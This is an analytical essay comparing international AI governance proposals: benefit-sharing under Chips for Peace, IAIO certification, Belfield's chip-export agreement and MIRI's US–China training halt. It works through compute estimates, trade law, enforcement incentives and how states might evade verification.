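"Chips for Peace" raises doubts about how its own proposal would be administered. Nobody knows whether governments could verify compliance at a cost that they and their citizens would accept. The proposal also works best if private companies do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith. A government that came to see AI as vital to its security might commission frontier models or build them itself, and would then have to police its own project. It might also be lenient with a company that it regarded as a national champion. Peer review would be weakest in these cases, because foreign reviewers would be asking to see military work. Arms control bodies have also long been short of money, and the one proposed here would need a large budget.

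### What members could receive

O'Keefe told Frazier and colleagues that he was "really not sure" what benefit-sharing should look like. The fullest list of options is in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization. It groups the options by what the provider shares: resources for developing AI, such as chips, data and skilled people; access to finished models; or some of the money that AI earns.

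Benefit-sharing could serve many purposes, including economic development. If benefits are offered in return for accepting safety rules, it matters how much the recipient values them, how easily the provider can withdraw them, and what the recipient keeps if it breaks the agreement.

| Payment | Value to the recipient | Ease of withdrawal | What a defector keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips on its own soil | Very high if it has electricity and engineers; it can train or run models of its choice | Low; the provider can stop further deliveries and support | The chips, and any models it trains on them |
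| Remote computing time | High; similar uses, with no data center to build | High; the provider closes the account | Models and data already downloaded |
| Use of a model over the internet | High for ordinary users and software companies; no control over the model | High; the provider closes the account | Software built around the model, and saved answers |
| Cash | High; it can buy anything on sale, which may not include AI chips | High for future payments, very low for past ones | Everything already paid |

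Of the benefits a member could keep after leaving the agreement, chips are the most dangerous. Suppose a member receives 1,000 H100s, worth about $31 million at Scher and colleagues' 2025 price, to run AI models for its public services. If it leaves and uses them for training, they perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, assuming 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second per chip. That is slightly more than the estimated training compute of DeepSeek-V3. With 10,000 chips, the member could match GPT-4's training compute in about two months. Both calculations assume that the connections between chips are fast enough for training, which may not be true in a data center built only to run models.

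Such centers are among O'Keefe's own suggestions. He pointed out to Frazier and colleagues that a center for running models can have far fewer chips and use less electricity than one for training them. A provider could reduce the risk further by supplying chips designed to run models but not to train them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists several existing designs for running models efficiently, including Amazon's Inferentia, but warns that a determined owner could probably adapt today's versions for training.

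Remote computing is much easier to control. Dennis and colleagues note that a cloud provider can grant, adjust or withdraw access, and could classify customers' work to check that nobody is training a high-risk model. The customer also avoids a large purchase that would be hard to resell. But a customer could still use the computing time to train a model, download it and then break the agreement, so a provider that wants to prevent this has to monitor what the customer does.

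Sharing access to finished models costs little because software is cheap to copy, although running them still takes chips. But model access works as a reward only if states can't get it anyway. In January 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT in all but seven UN member states, and anyone could download models close to the frontier for free. A subsidy would still be worth something in the poorest countries, where Dennis and colleagues calculate that the $20 monthly subscription came to at least a fifth of average income. Members could also offer monitored use of private models more capable than those on the market, an option raised in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States could use benefit-sharing to win agreements.

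Belfield describes a more generous version in his plan for a joint AI project among US allies. The project could keep its model on central servers, or it could give the model to a licensed company in each member state, which would adapt it and sell access there. A local company can serve local needs better and keep working if the connection to the central servers fails, but the project can't take back the company's copy of the model.

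Cash is the most flexible payment because a recipient can spend it on clinics or power lines if it needs those more than AI. The money might come from taxes, from a global fund that owns shares in AI companies, or from a "windfall clause", under which companies promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. The record of foreign aid isn't encouraging. Dennis and colleagues report that in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN aid target of 0.7 percent of national income.

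Poorer recipients also need several kinds of help at once. About a third of the world's people have no reliable internet connection, and chips are useless without a data center and power. According to Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide*, the United States had about 75 percent of the 23 gigawatts of data center capacity under construction worldwide in September 2025.

### A reason to join and a reason to stay

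If a state can keep a payment after leaving an agreement, the payment gives it a reason to join but not to stay. Suppose the safety rules cost a member $10 million a year. Chips worth $31 million, delivered on the first day, might persuade it to sign. A year later, it would own the chips whether or not it complied, so breaking the rules would save it $10 million a year. If it instead received a service worth $15 million a year that stopped when it broke the rules, complying would leave it $5 million better off each year.

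This argument favors benefits that the provider can withdraw, but the recipient also has to be able to trust the provider. If the recipient sees a one-in-five chance each year that the provider will cut off the service for reasons of its own, it can expect about five years of service on average, so it would be unwise to rebuild its tax office around the service. Dennis and colleagues point out that a state that had planned on the benefits could end up more vulnerable than before if the provider reneged. The provider might also wait until the recipient depended on its models and then threaten to withdraw them over an unrelated policy.

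Recipients have little protection against this. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question what recourse they would have if a party with sole control of AI development broke its promises. In *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026) ask the G7 for enforceable guarantees of "safe and durable access" to compute, data, models and platforms. If those guarantees were unconditional, they would also protect a state that cheated.

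The benefits that give a state the most independence are the hardest to take back. A state with chips inside its borders and a local copy of a model depends less on foreign suppliers, so cutting it off hurts it less. Skills are even harder to withdraw, as Fuhrmann's work on civilian nuclear assistance suggests.

Providers can reduce this conflict by delivering benefits over time. A member might get a small local data center for its public services, remote computing time for larger projects, and replacement chips each year as the old ones age. If it defected, it would keep the data center but lose the rest. To protect the member, providers could agree to withdraw benefits only after a body in which recipients also have votes finds that the member has defected. This seems better than providing everything at once, although it still relies on the United States to respect a finding it dislikes.

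Installments may not satisfy a state with a frontier program of its own. *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefits that leave the balance of power largely unchanged from "power-sharing", which changes it. Money and monitored access to models are usually benefits of the first kind, while receiving a frontier model's weights or a veto over its release would shift power. A state that gave up its program for ordinary benefits would have to trust a provider that might later become too strong to punish for breaking its word. A large reward for stopping could also tempt states to speed up their programs first to gain bargaining power.

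Sharing technology can also bring a lagging rival close enough to the leader that racing becomes worthwhile, a possible side effect that Dennis and colleagues take from theoretical models of AI competition. Neither problem matters much for the great majority of countries, which have no frontier program to give up or accelerate.

### Complaints from those who would receive, and from those who would pay

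O'Keefe acknowledges that some people in the Global South think the IAEA's benefit-sharing programs have fallen short of their aspirations. The agency's budget helps explain this complaint, because it pays for inspections mainly from members' mandatory dues but for technical cooperation mostly from voluntary contributions. Dennis and colleagues add that the NPT's restrictions, which non-nuclear states accepted for global security, created lasting inequalities that have become more contentious over time.

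Belfield cites the Nagoya Protocol as an example of benefit-sharing designed as a deal. It promises countries a share of the benefits when others use their genetic resources. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) object that such exchanges usually fail in health research. Poorer countries provide genetic material, laboratories in rich countries use it to develop products for pandemics, and the poorer countries then struggle to get those products. Wiaterek and Snoeij expect AI benefit-sharing to reinforce the dominance of the United States and China unless countries with bargaining power, such as India with its huge market, press for better terms.

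When Frazier and colleagues raised the charge of neocolonialism with O'Keefe, he replied that a catastrophe caused by AI would also harm countries that had gained little from the technology. He argued that leaving AI unregulated would therefore be unjust to them too, and he sees generous benefit-sharing as the way to make regulation fair. This is a fair defense of having rules, but it doesn't settle who writes them, although his proposal would give recipients a part in the drafting from the start.

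A harder objection is that leading states could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to ease the restrictions in return for concessions, as Dennis and colleagues warn. A country that could already buy chips freely gains nothing if suppliers cut it off and then offer the chips back with conditions. Chips for Peace would leave such a country better off only if the shared benefits were worth more than the access it had before.

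Researchers who start from the needs of poorer countries may still accept limits. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines redistribution, technology transfer and training with non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. Dennis and colleagues suggest discussing benefit-sharing at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which might give more of these countries a say. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026) proposes an "AI Capacity and Access Framework" as one of the Dialogue's outcomes.

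The states that would share their technology have their own objections. JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a sympathetic response to O'Keefe on a Harvard law journal's website, asks what the United States would gain by sharing its most advanced technology, since recipients might contribute nothing in return or even use it against the United States or its allies. The article answers that China could otherwise make the offer first and build its own alliance. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites a commercial argument, that benefit-sharing could appeal to leading states that want a larger share of the world market.

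O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies should be allowed to join. He concedes that if China builds an independent chip industry, an agreement without it would be much weaker. The JOLT Digest article proposes admitting countries that aren't fully like-minded but could become technologically independent, because excluding them might lead to a rival coalition. Those countries would also be the hardest to hold to the agreement, since they need the shared benefits least and could do the most with any chips they kept.

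## Certification before export: the International AI Organization and the Secure Chips Agreement

Chips for Peace relies mainly on its members to review one another. Two other proposals would have an international body approve a state before suppliers ship it large numbers of chips. Trager and colleagues, twelve authors from universities, research institutes and Microsoft, published the first in August 2023. Belfield wrote the second in September 2024 and posted it online in July 2025. Trager and colleagues would have the body audit a state's regulators, while Belfield would have it monitor the companies and data centers themselves.

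### Auditing the regulator

The International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify states, not companies. Its auditors would check whether a state has written the international standards into its law and can enforce them. Civil aviation works roughly like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results, but it can't ground airlines. National authorities impose the penalties. If a country's oversight falls short, the US Federal Aviation Administration can ban all of that country's airlines from operating in the United States, including those with spotless records.

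Trager and colleagues chose this design largely to protect secrets. A foreign inspector who examined a frontier model thoroughly would learn a good deal about how to train one, and some governments might send inspectors for that purpose. Under the IAIO, international auditors would deal with national regulators, who would deal with the companies. Some secrets could still leak through the standards. The right threshold in FLOP depends on how efficient the best algorithms are, so a state that pressed for a lower threshold might reveal that its companies had found a better method. The IAIO could sometimes accept a recommended standard without the technical explanation, much as the IAEA accepts intelligence from governments that won't reveal their sources.

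To earn certification, a state might have to license frontier training runs, the companies that develop frontier models, and large data centers. Before training a frontier model (for example, one trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP), a developer would tell the regulator what data, methods and hardware it planned to use, and the developer or an outside evaluator would assess the risks. The developer's own license would depend on its security and its record. Data centers with more than, say, 1,000 chips would have to account for every chip they bought, turn away unlicensed customers and report frontier training.

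Under these example thresholds, a data center less than a third of the licensing size could host a training run that needs a license, and its operator would have no duty to report it. At the rate used earlier, 290 H100s reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. Trager and colleagues suggest that limiting a data center's total FLOP per second might work better than limiting its number of chips. They are probably right, since each new generation of chips is faster.

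Governments with no AI experts could ask the IAIO to monitor companies for them, while keeping the power to punish. Trager and colleagues cite Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared his agency's inspections to those of an elevator company and observed that a sign saying the building's owner had checked the elevator might be less credible. This is a good argument for the service, but it also counts against the rest of the design, because the United States and China have most of the important AI companies and would monitor those companies themselves.

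### Closing markets to uncertified AI

The IAIO would impose no penalties itself. Its members would pass laws that allow the import or sale of AI products only if every jurisdiction in the supply chain has a certificate. Suppose a company in an uncertified state trains a model, and a firm in a certified state builds a medical app on it. Members would refuse the app, which would give the firm a reason to choose another model and the model's developer a reason to lobby its government for better regulation.

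The rule gets harder to apply as AI enters more products. A customs officer can't tell by looking at a car whether an uncertified model helped design the brakes. Certified and uncertified timber also look alike, so the Forest Stewardship Council traces wood through every owner. Software often crosses borders without passing through customs, and Trager and colleagues accept that existing trade controls would have to develop to handle it. I suspect members would end up with a narrower ban on models and services sold as AI. That would still hurt a state whose companies sell AI abroad, but it would have little effect on a state that trains a model for its own army, and Trager and colleagues leave military AI to other agreements.

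An advantage of an import ban is that any large market can use it, even one without a chip industry. In a commentary summarized in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and the EU's members make access to their combined markets conditional on independent audits and pre-release safety tests. This would also use market access as leverage, but over companies instead of states.

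This leverage matters more while the United States, the main chip supplier, stays out. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion column in The Indian Express, reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, rejected centralized international control of AI at the UN Security Council. Twenty countries and the European Union signed a call to keep AI under human control, possibly through a global oversight body, but the United States did not. Together, the signatories could close their markets to uncertified AI. They couldn't directly control Nvidia's exports, although the machines that print the chips come from the Netherlands, which is in the EU.

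Controls on chip exports are an optional part of the IAIO plan. Members could refuse to sell chips, models and other AI inputs to uncertified states. They could also adopt the "no undercut" policy of existing export control groups, which stops a buyer from shopping around for a more willing seller. Certification would be necessary for these exports but would not guarantee them. Even if a state regulated AI perfectly, an exporter could refuse to sell to it because of that state's foreign policy. This makes access to chips a weak incentive for good regulation.

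### Making members enforce the rules

Trade penalties suffer from free-riding. Suppose an uncertified state wants to buy AI servers, and one member's companies would earn $2 billion from the sale. If that member refuses, it bears the whole loss, while every other member shares the gain in safety. Each member would therefore prefer that the others refuse, and eventually one of them sells.

Trager and colleagues would make enforcement a condition of certification, after some lead time. A state that failed to put the trade restrictions into its own law would lose its certificate and its access to the other members' markets. If the member in the example earns $10 billion a year from selling AI products to the others, the $2 billion sale is no longer attractive. The other members would have to close their markets to a state that lost its certificate in order to keep their own. A government that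 wanted to be lenient with an offender would have to persuade the rest to change the rules, so the collective action problem would fall on opponents of enforcement instead of its supporters.

The rule works less well against a very large member. If the United States sold the servers, the others would have to ignore the rule or lose trade with the world's biggest AI industry. Many would ignore it, and if they expected one another to do so, the threat of losing their own certificates would not deter them. Trager and colleagues concede that the departure of a few key markets could set off a cascade that reduced the agreement to voluntary enforcement or ended it. Knowing this, the IAIO's auditors might hesitate to fail a large state. The stricter rule would also probably take more political will to launch.

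There is some evidence that enforcement through trade works. Trager and colleagues say that a similar requirement has succeeded in parts of maritime regulation, and they cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues that found treaties enforced through trade and finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. They also report that 76 percent of countries complied with the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force, the money-laundering body, in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. This suggests that the IAIO could change laws, but it is weaker evidence that the IAIO could change behavior, since, as they acknowledge, nobody has a good measure of how much money criminals launder. Their aviation figures, which show fewer accidents in 2019 than in 1944 despite far more passengers, are harder to use as evidence because aircraft also improved greatly in those 75 years.

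### Would trade law allow it?

A state that lost its markets this way could complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules restrict discrimination against foreign goods and services. In an appendix, Trager and colleagues conclude that the import and export restrictions look lawful at first sight, if trade law covers AI at all, which they call debatable. The main WTO agreements let governments take measures necessary to protect life or health, as long as these are not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. They also let a state take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests. A separate agreement on technical barriers to trade favors rules based on international standards, which the IAIO could supply.

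A government that relies on the exception for life and health may have to pass a "necessity test". WTO panels consider:

- how important the protected interest is;
- how much the measure contributes to protecting it;
- how far the measure restricts trade;
- whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

Trager and colleagues think the risks from AI are serious enough to satisfy the first condition and to justify substantial restrictions. Whether the controls meet the other conditions depends on the details, but they expect the controls to do so if they actually reduce the risks.

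I think the proposal is too optimistic about alternatives. Because the IAIO certifies whole states, its members would turn away a harmless translation program from an uncertified country. That country could argue that members should test the program instead, as they test imported medicines. Members would have to reply that the ban is meant to change how the country regulates its most dangerous models, which testing a translation program can't do. That reply is reasonable, but a trade panel would have to accept a ban on safe goods as a way to pressure a government. The appendix says only that the exceptions "arguably" cover how a company made a product, rather than the product itself.

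The security exception gives governments more freedom, but one of the clauses that Trager and colleagues cite applies in time of war or another emergency in international relations. Weak AI regulation abroad is not obviously either. Refusing to export advanced chips would probably be easier to defend on security grounds than refusing to import software, because armies use the chips too.

### Inspecting the companies: Belfield's agency and agreement

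Belfield's International AI Agency would inspect companies and their computing clusters, not just the national regulator. He describes this as a difference of degree from the IAIO, but it could determine whether anyone catches a violation. If a company trained a large model without telling the authorities, even in a state with good laws and competent officials, an auditor of the regulator might find all the files in order. An inspector in the data center would be more likely to find the training run.

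Belfield would introduce the inspections slowly. The agency would begin by comparing what companies publish with what they promised, then add remote monitoring that doesn't reveal what the chips are computing. Much later, inspectors might visit the largest clusters and check randomly chosen racks for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment. He is cautious because Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control during the Cold War, and in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets.

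The two plans also differ in how much their penalties depend on chips. Belfield points out that the IAEA is backed by a non-proliferation treaty, the NPT, while the aviation, shipping and banking bodies that inspired the IAIO are not. His Secure Chips Agreement would back the new agency as the NPT backs the IAEA. Members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. A state that failed could try again once it had corrected the problems.

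Belfield doesn't say how many chips count as a large quantity, and even small annual purchases could add up. At the rate used earlier, about 8,000 H100s can complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. If suppliers considered 2,000 chips a year harmless and sold that many to a non-compliant state, it would have enough for such a run after four years. Limiting the total number of chips a state may own would be safer than limiting its annual purchases, but suppliers could do this only if they knew how many chips the state already had.

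He would reach the agreement in four phases:

1. Chipmakers give every advanced chip a unique ID, and a registry records each transfer from the factory to the chip's destruction. Belfield thinks that reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to begin with.
2. A chain of custody makes the last recorded holder answer for any chip that goes missing, and auditors check the records at random.
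3. New chips carry hardware that can confirm their location, limit how many of them work together or stop them from running without outside approval.
4. Members make exports conditional on the agency's safeguards and withhold large quantities of chips from states outside the system.

Only the last phase contains the trade. The first three would also help the United States and its allies enforce their existing export controls, and Belfield counts this as an advantage because governments can start without committing to the rest. This caution makes sense while so much is uncertain. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) considered a non-proliferation regime, a verification regime and an international monopoly on AI, and concluded that it was too soon to tell which was most feasible. But for a country that buys chips, Belfield's order means years of closer tracking before anyone offers it anything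 in return. It might also weaken the suppliers' interest in phase four, since by then they would be much better able to refuse chips on any grounds they liked.

### What a cut-off does to chips already installed

The agreement relies mainly on the threat of cutting off chip supplies. Belfield calls it crucial that advanced chips are "hard to stockpile", because a company that can't buy the next generation can no longer compete.

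This is true of the race, but chips that have already been delivered keep working. Suppose a state has bought 100,000 H100s, which would cost about $3.1 billion at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give. At the rate used earlier, these chips would complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. If inspectors needed two weeks to notice the run and the members needed another month to agree on a penalty, the model would be finished before any delivery was canceled.

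The state feels the penalty later, and its severity depends on how fast everyone else advances. Belfield's figures for 2024 and 2030 imply that the compute used in frontier training runs could grow about three and a half times a year. The table below shows the position of the state with 100,000 H100s after a cut-off at the 10²⁶ level. Its last column assumes that the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year.

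| Years after the cut-off | Size of a frontier run elsewhere | Time the state needs to match that run | Time it needs for a model as capable as the 10²⁶ FLOP model of year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 29 days | 29 days |
| 1 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | about 100 days | 10 days |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1 year | 3 days |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP | about 13 years | 9 hours |
| 6 | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | about 160 years | 1 hour |

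These rough figures assume that the state keeps up with new algorithms, gets no more compute from smugglers, foreign clouds or its own factories, and doesn't need its chips for anything else. Some chips would break, but even if a tenth of them failed each year, about two-thirds would still work after four years. If frontier runs grow more slowly than Belfield imagined, the state could keep competing for longer.

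Still, the two right-hand columns move in opposite directions, and I don't think any reasonable change to the assumptions would alter that. Within about two years the cut-off makes it impractical for the state to match a frontier run, but it never takes away the model the state could train on the first day. The cut-off is therefore a safeguard if only the newest and largest models are dangerous, but it comes too late if a model of 10²⁶ FLOP is already enough to help someone make a biological weapon.

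So the threat should work best on governments that want a lasting AI industry, such as a Gulf state that hopes to rent computing power to the world and would lose a great deal if it were stuck with old chips. A government that wants one particular military capability has much less to lose, because it can buy its chips, comply until they arrive and then break the agreement once.

Suppliers could respond by selling fewer chips at a time, so that no buyer ever has enough to do a forbidden training run quickly. But this would reduce the reward for accepting the limits, since a buyer with a few thousand chips can't build much of an AI industry.

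Belfield's third phase offers another solution, which he calls remote enforcement. Each chip would have a small extra processor that needed a regularly renewed digital certificate, and without one the chip would slow down or stop. Members could then disable chips that a state already owned. But this would work only on chips built with the feature, so the 100,000 H100s in the example would keep working. Buyers would also have to depend every day on whoever issued the certificates. As with shared benefits, they would probably want that power held by a body in which they had votes, and some might refuse even then.

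### Compute havens and hierarchy

Like O'Keefe, Belfield considers the possibility that a country with lax rules would attract developers. He calls such a country a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven. He argues that states which regulate their own developers would not want a haven to undercut their security and industries, so they would have no reason to export advanced chips to it. It supports his argument that a compute haven needs tens of thousands of imported chips, while a tax haven needs little more than a law and some bank accounts.

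Belfield's reply doesn't cover a haven that stockpiled chips before the agreement began, or one inside the agreement whose government signs everything and then hires too few inspectors. Monitoring facilities should catch the second kind more easily than auditing laws would. His reply also assumes that supplier countries will stay united. Chip companies would profit from a haven's orders and would press their governments to allow them. Belfield expects shared worries about frontier AI, and the suppliers' alliances with the United States, to outweigh that pressure. The Secure Chips Agreement could also adopt the IAIO's rule that members must enforce the restrictions or lose their own certificates, which would give suppliers another reason to stay united.

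Belfield also expects critics to say, as many do of the NPT, that the agreement unfairly divides the world into states that may have a dangerous capability and states that may not. He names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large chip buyers that might resent the limits. He replies that critics should compare the agreement with existing export controls, which he expected to continue because both American parties supported them. His most direct example is China, which could get no advanced chips under the 2024 controls but would have a way to get them under the agreement. A conditional offer is better than a refusal for a state in that position, but it doesn't help a state that could already buy the chips it needed.

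On paper, the agreement is fairer than the NPT, which permanently divided states into two classes. Any state could qualify for chips by meeting the agency's standards, and suppliers would have to meet them too. In practice, the penalty would fall on buyers. If the agency found that the United States had broken the rules, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from it. They seem very unlikely to do so, because the United States designs most of the chips and several of them rely on it for defense. The IAIO's import ban has a better chance of restraining a supplier, because American AI companies want to sell in Europe and Asia, and governments there can refuse them entry without stopping chip shipments.

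## A US–China halt on large training runs, with chips only for members

None of the suppliers in Belfield's agreement could realistically punish the United States. Scher and colleagues, the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), propose an agreement that the United States and China would lead together, checking on each other. Their November 2025 draft is the strictest of the four proposals. It would stop frontier training until researchers know how to control an AI much smarter than people, which could take decades.

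### What members give up

Members would accept a ban on new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and a lower limit, 10²³ FLOP, on further training of existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and anyone could download many of them. Governments can't recall downloaded copies, but they can try to stop people from using large amounts of compute to improve them.

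Universities as well as large companies would need approval for training runs of 10²² FLOP or more. Suppose a Brazilian university wants to train a language model with 10²³ FLOP, which takes about 29 H100s running for 100 days. It would give its code to the agreement's technical body and let the body's staff examine its data. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing. The code could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could make exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as medical software or self-driving cars, even above the 10²⁴ limit.

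Members would also prohibit or monitor research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, spreads training across scattered sites, or improves AI chips. Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce this because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers. But they also count about 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences and millions who have basic technical knowledge of AI.

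Each member would have 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents on its territory and bring it into a declared, monitored facility. The owner would keep the chips and could use them remotely, as cloud customers do now.

The cluster limit has to be this low because the training limit is low. The 290 H100s needed for a 100-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP would fill only about 36 eight-chip servers and would have cost about $9 million in 2025. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find data centers with 100,000 chips easily, and those with 10,000 probably without much trouble. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and think finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. A forbidden run could therefore use a cluster that inspectors might not find, and a violator could also use 100 chips for 290 days. Satellite images won't reveal a project of that size, so the authorities would depend on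 sales records, police work and informants.

### What members receive

The draft allows chip purchases and continued use of existing models. In a post defending the agreement, MIRI adds access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial uses, and technical help and cost-sharing for poorer members. MIRI expects the United States, China and other large economies to pay for most of the early monitoring.

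The terms for chipmaking equipment are much tighter. Even a member could import it only if the United States and China both agreed, so India, for example, would need China's consent to import machines for an AI chip factory. Scher and colleagues worry that a country could join, build a chip industry and then leave, with factories that can keep producing AI chips for many years.

Besides the restrictions on AI chips and the equipment to make them, non-members would need authorization to buy any other chip made with a 28-nanometer process or a more advanced one, including the main processors of modern phones. The draft sets no presumption for or against approving these sales. The United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions, so each would have a say in whether phone makers in a non-member country could buy these chips.

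According to notes on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, another incentive to join is that members can make and own AI chips without a "protective response" from other states. Under the draft, such a response can include military strikes.

### Penalties, up to the use of force

If one member accuses another of a violation, the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The agreement's Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, can then order more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware or call for sanctions.

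Any member could also take what the draft calls protective actions against a state or company, inside or outside the agreement, that is credibly working toward superintelligence. Except in an emergency, the member should first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, it could sabotage computers, seize chip clusters or bomb data centers. It would have to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and it couldn't use the action to take territory or overthrow a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

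The draft's definitions broaden these powers by counting any unauthorized development that breaks the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. This would include a company secretly using 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a translation model. The response would still have to be proportionate, but the state that acted would be the first to judge whether it was.

### Two vetoes, or a council of fifteen

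The Executive Council decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto any decision, even one to carry out a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected secret site. If Chinese intelligence found signs of an undeclared data center in Nevada, the United States could block the visit. China would still have its own intelligence, its inspectors at declared sites and the threat of acting alone, but each country could block inspections of its secret sites, where it would be most likely to cheat.

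*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version published with the book, has the same training limits but gives other countries much more power.

| | Agreement of November 2025 | Draft published with the book |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | The United States and China, which may add members | Fifteen states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected ones |
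| Decisions | Consensus | Mostly by majority |
| Challenge inspections | Both leaders must agree | A majority can order one |
| Runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors approve in writing | Silence for 30 days counts as approval, unless the agency asks for more time |
| Training techniques | Only those on an approved list | No approved list |
| Chip production | The council may cap yearly output | No cap |
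| Information on declared runs | Goes to the United States and China | Stays with the agency unless it finds a violation |

The book's draft would be fairer to smaller members and harder on the United States and China, since a majority could send inspectors to Nevada over American objections. That gives the two leaders a reason to refuse it. The November version requires less of them, but other members would accept foreign control of their training runs without a vote on who exercises it.

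### How better algorithms wear down a fixed limit

Before either draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP and safety rules for developers above 10²¹ FLOP. The treaty would also have banned the use of systems above the 10²⁴ limit, which by Belfield's estimate would have included GPT-4. Miotti expected better algorithms to reduce the compute needed to train dangerous systems, so he wanted members to review the limit every year. His treaty has no rule that withholds chips from non-members.

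Scher and colleagues' figure for this, a threefold fall in the compute needed each year, comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. Suppose a model takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train when the agreement starts. If progress continued at that rate, later developers would need far less:

| Years after the start | FLOP needed for the same capability | H100s needed for 100 days | Time needed with 16 H100s |
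|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 290 | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 96 | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 32 | 200 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 11 | 67 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 4 | 22 days |

A few months later, the compute needed to train the model would fall below 10²² FLOP, and a developer could train it without telling anyone. The largest legal run, at 10²⁴ FLOP, would also become more powerful. After two years, it would achieve what took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start, which is nearly twice the estimated training compute of gpt-oss-120B, a near-frontier model that OpenAI released in 2025.

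The rate is uncertain. After four years, a cluster of 16 H100s would still need almost four months if the compute requirement only halved each year, but three days if it fell fivefold each year. Ho and colleagues' study also predates the gains that OpenAI's o-series models made at inference. Progress can come in jumps, too. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement 7.2-fold on its own, equal to about two years of normal progress.

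If the agreement's restrictions on research slowed progress so much that algorithms became only 1.2 times as efficient each year, the hundredfold saving that takes about four years at the old rate would take 25. A halt of several decades depends at least as much on this slowdown as on control of the chips, although ideas are much easier to hide than data centers.

The draft lets the head of the technical body lower the limits immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both leaders approved it. Members would hold a full review every three years, but only the Executive Council could amend the text. Scher and colleagues present the need for consensus as protection against pressure to loosen the rules, but it also makes them hard to tighten. If the United States and China disagreed, the limit would stay at 10²⁴ FLOP while models trained within it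 improved.

Scher and colleagues also assumed, as of August 2025, that existing models couldn't do much to advance AI research by themselves. If these models can, limits on training aren't enough, because developers could use the permitted models to find better algorithms. Inspectors would then have to check what people ask those models to do, which Scher and colleagues expect to be much harder than spotting a training run.

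### Leaving the agreement, and ending it

To withdraw, a member would have to give 12 months' notice and, as under the NPT, cite extraordinary events. During those months it would have to destroy all its chipmaking equipment and every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, or send them abroad into the council's control. The NPT imposed no comparable duty on North Korea. The member could still face protective actions after leaving.

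A government that had lost faith in the agreement would probably not spend a year dismantling its AI industry. The duty might still be useful as a warning, because if a state gave notice but left its chips in place, the others would have a good idea of its intentions while their inspectors were still in its data centers. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that they left out of the draft, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters.

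In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke considers how such an agreement should end. He examined earlier arms control and environmental treaties and found none that specifies when its purpose has been achieved and it can end. For AI, he wants a condition that reflects the actual danger and that all members can verify, but these aims conflict. A fixed date is easy to verify but doesn't show whether AI has become safe. Progress in safety research is a better measure of the danger, but governments may not trust the experts who judge it. A low number of AI accidents wouldn't show that more powerful systems were safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause accidents on purpose.

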